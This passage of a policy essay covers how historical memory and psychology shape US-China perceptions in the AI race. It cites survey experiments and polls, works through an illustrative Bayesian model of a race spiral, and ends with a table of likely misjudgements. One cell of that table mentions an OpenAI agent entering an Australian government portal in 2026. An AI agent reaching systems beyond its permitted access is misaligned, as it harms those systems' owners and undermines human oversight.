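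Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded some respondents of facts that scholars expect to calm the two countries' fears of each other, including their economic interdependence, their nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat, so a speech pointing out that the United States and China need each other's supply chains will probably not reduce it either.

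Trying to understand a rival does not guarantee success. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 839 Americans. Half said why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration and rated nine kinds of harm, and the other half guessed those ratings. Only guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance, although the others' answers showed that they were trying. The task involved no foreign language, secrecy or enemy. An American who sees nothing threatening in a chip-tracking device may find it very hard to work out why it frightens a Chinese regulator.

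### Abbe's perspective paradox

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reviews several decades of psychology on how Americans and East Asians see each other. Abbe describes a "perspective paradox" in which competition makes it more important to understand a rival but also makes people worse at it. Considering another person's point of view helps people find common interests when they are cooperating, but when they are competing it draws their attention to threats and makes them more willing to deceive. In a money-sharing game, students in Zhejiang province who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive.

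Abbe thinks Chinese observers may be slightly better at seeing things from another person's point of view. In one experiment, a partner told participants which objects to move on a grid, some of which the partner couldn't see. Sixty-five percent of the Americans asked for clarification or moved a wrong object at least once, while only one Chinese participant did. But a similar experiment found that British and Taiwanese adults made much the same errors, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve standard tasks found very few differences. Even if the advantage is real, Kertzer's surveys suggest that it doesn't extend to judging what Americans intend.

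Her points about Americans are more useful for AI. American participants tend to explain what people do by their character and neglect their circumstances. In negotiations, Americans often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. They also describe negotiating in terms of war and sport, while Chinese negotiators more often compare it to a marathon. Someone with these habits would readily conclude that China builds data centres because it is aggressive, and would pay less attention to export controls or the ageing workforce, which might also explain the building.

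Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China launched missiles near the island. According to Abbe, American leaders later noted that each side had been "overinterpreting actions and underinterpreting restraint." Restraint in AI would be particularly easy to miss, because satellites can't photograph a laboratory's decision not to train a model.

Abbe recommends perspective seeking, which means asking and checking what the other side thinks instead of imagining it. She wants analysts to state their assumptions and test them, and leaders to slow decisions down. She also recommends more language training and study abroad. Her research covers how ministries and parties shape decisions less fully, as she acknowledges.

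### Committees and strong countries

Officials usually judge a rival in groups, but this may not correct their mistakes. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with individuals in a large experiment. Participants judged how determined an adversary was, then received new information. Groups started with higher estimates of the adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less. If a committee bases its first impression of China on the Soviet Union, later Chinese signals may do little to change it.

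In three earlier group experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour tough policies. Neither appointing a leader nor mixing people with different backgrounds reduced these biases much. Most of this research used ordinary people, but the findings may still apply to political elites. Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments that gave the same treatments to elites and to the public, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated the differences between them.

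*The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) found that people worried more about a threat when they imagined leading a stronger country. In July 2021, Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read the same 10 percent chance that the neighbour would eventually use such weapons against them. Some led a country much stronger than the neighbour, with a 90 percent chance of destroying the nuclear programme in an attack. The others led a country of similar strength, with a 10 percent chance of destroying it. Those with the stronger country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale.

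Pomeroy repeated the experiment in 2024 with 1,434 American adults, and again the leaders of strong countries thought the neighbour more aggressive than the leaders of weak ones did, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more inclined to attack, by 1.21 points out of ten, but this is less surprising because their attacks were more likely to succeed. He attributes their extra fear to powerful people relying more on gut feeling. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia was growing stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats.

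The effects on perceived threat are small, and the Russian survey can't show what caused what. Still, if Pomeroy is right, Washington would not feel safe even with its laboratories well ahead, and Beijing would not relax as Chinese laboratories caught up. Many people who want to win the AI race expect winning to let their country stop worrying.

### What the polls say

American opinion of China has improved a little. According to Pew Research Center surveys that Abbe cites, 27 percent of Americans viewed China favourably in 2026, up from 14 percent in 2023. But 71 percent still viewed it unfavourably, and 60 percent called it a competitor. The share who called it an enemy had reached 42 percent in 2024. Abbe suspects that American attitudes have become more like the hostile ones Kertzer and his colleagues found in China in 2016.

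Dislike of a rival can distort estimates of what it will do. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, found that people who disliked China expected it to be more determined in a crisis, and that dislike predicted this expectation about as strongly as beliefs about China's military and economic power did. A tough Chinese statement will therefore make the strongest impression on people who already oppose a compromise.

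Politicians who assume that American voters care only about beating China in AI are probably mistaken. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, 79 percent of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9 percent preferred speed. American elites have misjudged the public before. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was.

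Pollsters seem to have asked Chinese people about the race itself much less often. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and enthusiasm for AI isn't the same as wanting to beat America. But the result suggests that the Chinese public would put little pressure on Beijing to slow down.

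Chinese opinion could also limit what Beijing can concede. In a 2015 survey experiment, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for a Chinese leader to back down in a territorial dispute. People approved more if the leader gave reasons such as China's peaceful identity or the cost of conflict to its development, but less if the leader gave in to American military threats. Beijing would probably find it harder to accept an AI limit that Washington demanded under threat than the same limit proposed by both countries. Quek later found, during the trade war, that American claims of victory could make it harder for the Chinese government to calm a dispute, even when the United States was backing down.

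### An illustrative calculation

A small model can show how memory might keep two countries racing even when both would prefer to stop. The numbers below are invented, and only the reasoning matters. A government chooses whether to hold back or race, without knowing what its rival will choose. Its payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

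Suppose a government values the outcome at 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3, so a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or race should race.

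Suppose the government starts at p = 0.3, where p is the probability that its rival is restrained, and that friendly signals, such as a conciliatory speech or a published safety test, are 1.6 times as likely from a restrained rival as from a racing one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each signal multiplies the odds by 1.6. The odds start at 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and must reach 2, which is a p of about 0.67. The government needs four friendly signals, because three raise p only to 0.64 and a fourth raises it to 0.74.

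Now suppose the government believes, because of its historical memory, that this rival lies, so it gives each friendly signal half as much weight. In Bayes' rule, each signal then multiplies the odds by the square root of 1.6, about 1.26. Six signals now bring p only to 0.64, and the seventh brings it to 0.69. The government needs seven, and it may not be patient enough to wait for them.

Unfriendly signals make the difference larger. Suppose a restrained rival sends a friendly signal 80 percent of the time and a racing rival 50 percent of the time. The restrained rival is then 1.6 times as likely to send a friendly signal, and the racing rival is 2.5 times as likely to send an unfriendly one, so one unfriendly signal cancels about two friendly ones. If memory halves the weight of friendly signals but leaves unfriendly ones at full weight, one unfriendly signal cancels about four. Each government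 is racing because it distrusts the other, and the other will see that racing as an unfriendly signal.

A signal that a racing rival would be reluctant to send shortens the process. Suppose the rival lets foreign inspectors into a large data centre, which a restrained rival would do half the time and a racing one only a tenth of the time. Because this signal is five times as likely from a restrained rival, it alone would raise p from 0.3 to 0.68. Even at half weight, it would reduce the number of signals needed from seven to five, including the inspection.

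Signals between governments may work less well than their senders expect. In three experiments, listed in the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK*, Quek found that people with more resolve were more willing to pay to show it, but the people they were trying to impress did not respond as they expected. Later experiments found that one kind of signal, which Quek calls a reducible cost, could add credibility even when it was cheap. The sender pays in advance and can earn the money back by behaving as promised. A government that built monitoring equipment into its data centres would be paying such a cost if the equipment was useful only under an agreement.

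Researchers at CSET applied Quek's work to AI in 2023. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first chatbot so as not to speed up the industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and became the best-known company in the field, so the delay was costly. Competitors showed little sign of slowing down in return.

Inspections could also make it less dangerous to be wrong. If they let a government that held back alone find out early enough to recover something, its payoff might be 1 instead of 0. It would then need p to be only 1/2, so two friendly signals would be enough, or four if memory halved their weight.

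The model assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so it leaves out a rival that would rather win. If the rival valued winning at 5, it would race whatever it expected the other government to do, and it would have every reason to send friendly signals so that the other held back. An ambitious rival might even be more likely to send those signals than a restrained one, in which case each signal should lower p. A government in the model would instead become more trusting and hold back while its rival raced, which is the worst mistake it could make. The calculation therefore illustrates a spiral but can't establish whether the United States and China are in one.

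### The likely misjudgements

Several mistaken beliefs about AI could make one another look true. If American officials believe that Beijing is racing to AGI, they will tighten chip controls. Chinese officials who expect foreigners to keep China weak will take the controls as confirmation, build their own chips and refuse American tracking devices. To the Americans, China will then look like a country that is racing and has something to hide.

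Either side could also trust the other too much. Beijing might begin a secret crash programme to build AGI while Americans were still citing its lack of interest, or Washington might use a pause to get further ahead. Misplaced trust seems less likely than excessive suspicion, because few memories in either country encourage trust, but it could do more damage.

The beliefs in the table are likely misjudgements because the memory behind each would make people too sure of it. Any of them might still prove right, so the table gives evidence on both sides. The warning signs are things an outsider could notice in public statements or behaviour.

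| Belief | Who might hold it | Memory behind it | Evidence for | Evidence against | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is racing to AGI on Beijing's orders | American officials and AI executives | The German bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap | Heads of several Chinese companies want AGI, and the 2026 five-year plan mentions it | Beijing has set no date for AGI and has not pooled the country's computing power | American estimates describe what China could build and leave out what anyone has seen it build |
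| All American AI policy is one plan to hold China down | Chinese leaders and military analysts | The century of humiliation, the embargoes, the *Yinhe* and Belgrade | In 2022 the White House said it wanted as large a lead as possible | Washington has approved some chip sales, and American companies and agencies openly disagree | Chinese officials quote a senator or a company as if they spoke for the White House |
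| Enough pressure will keep China behind for good | American supporters of chip controls | CoCom and the Soviet collapse | Huawei produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia | The best Chinese models are months behind, and China spends a small share of its output on AI | Officials cite Chinese failures and Chinese successes alike as reasons for tighter controls |
| China can soon do without foreign chips | Chinese planners | "Two bombs, one satellite" and BeiDou | Huawei's sales are growing fast, and Beijing can make companies buy its chips | Huawei still uses foreign memory, and unofficial prices for Nvidia servers have soared | Beijing keeps blocking imports while Chinese laboratories postpone models for lack of chips |
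| A government that refuses inspection must be cheating | American officials | Soviet germ weapons and the Krasnoyarsk radar | Moscow did hide serious violations | Iraq obstructed inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes, and China admits inspectors to its chemical plants | American officials report a refusal as a violation without asking what else the site might reveal |
| The other side caused an AI accident on purpose | Officials in both countries | Belgrade for the Chinese, and Soviet lies about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for Americans | Both governments hack each other and rarely admit it | An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in 2026, and Australia is an American ally | A government announces a motive before its engineers have finished reading the logs |
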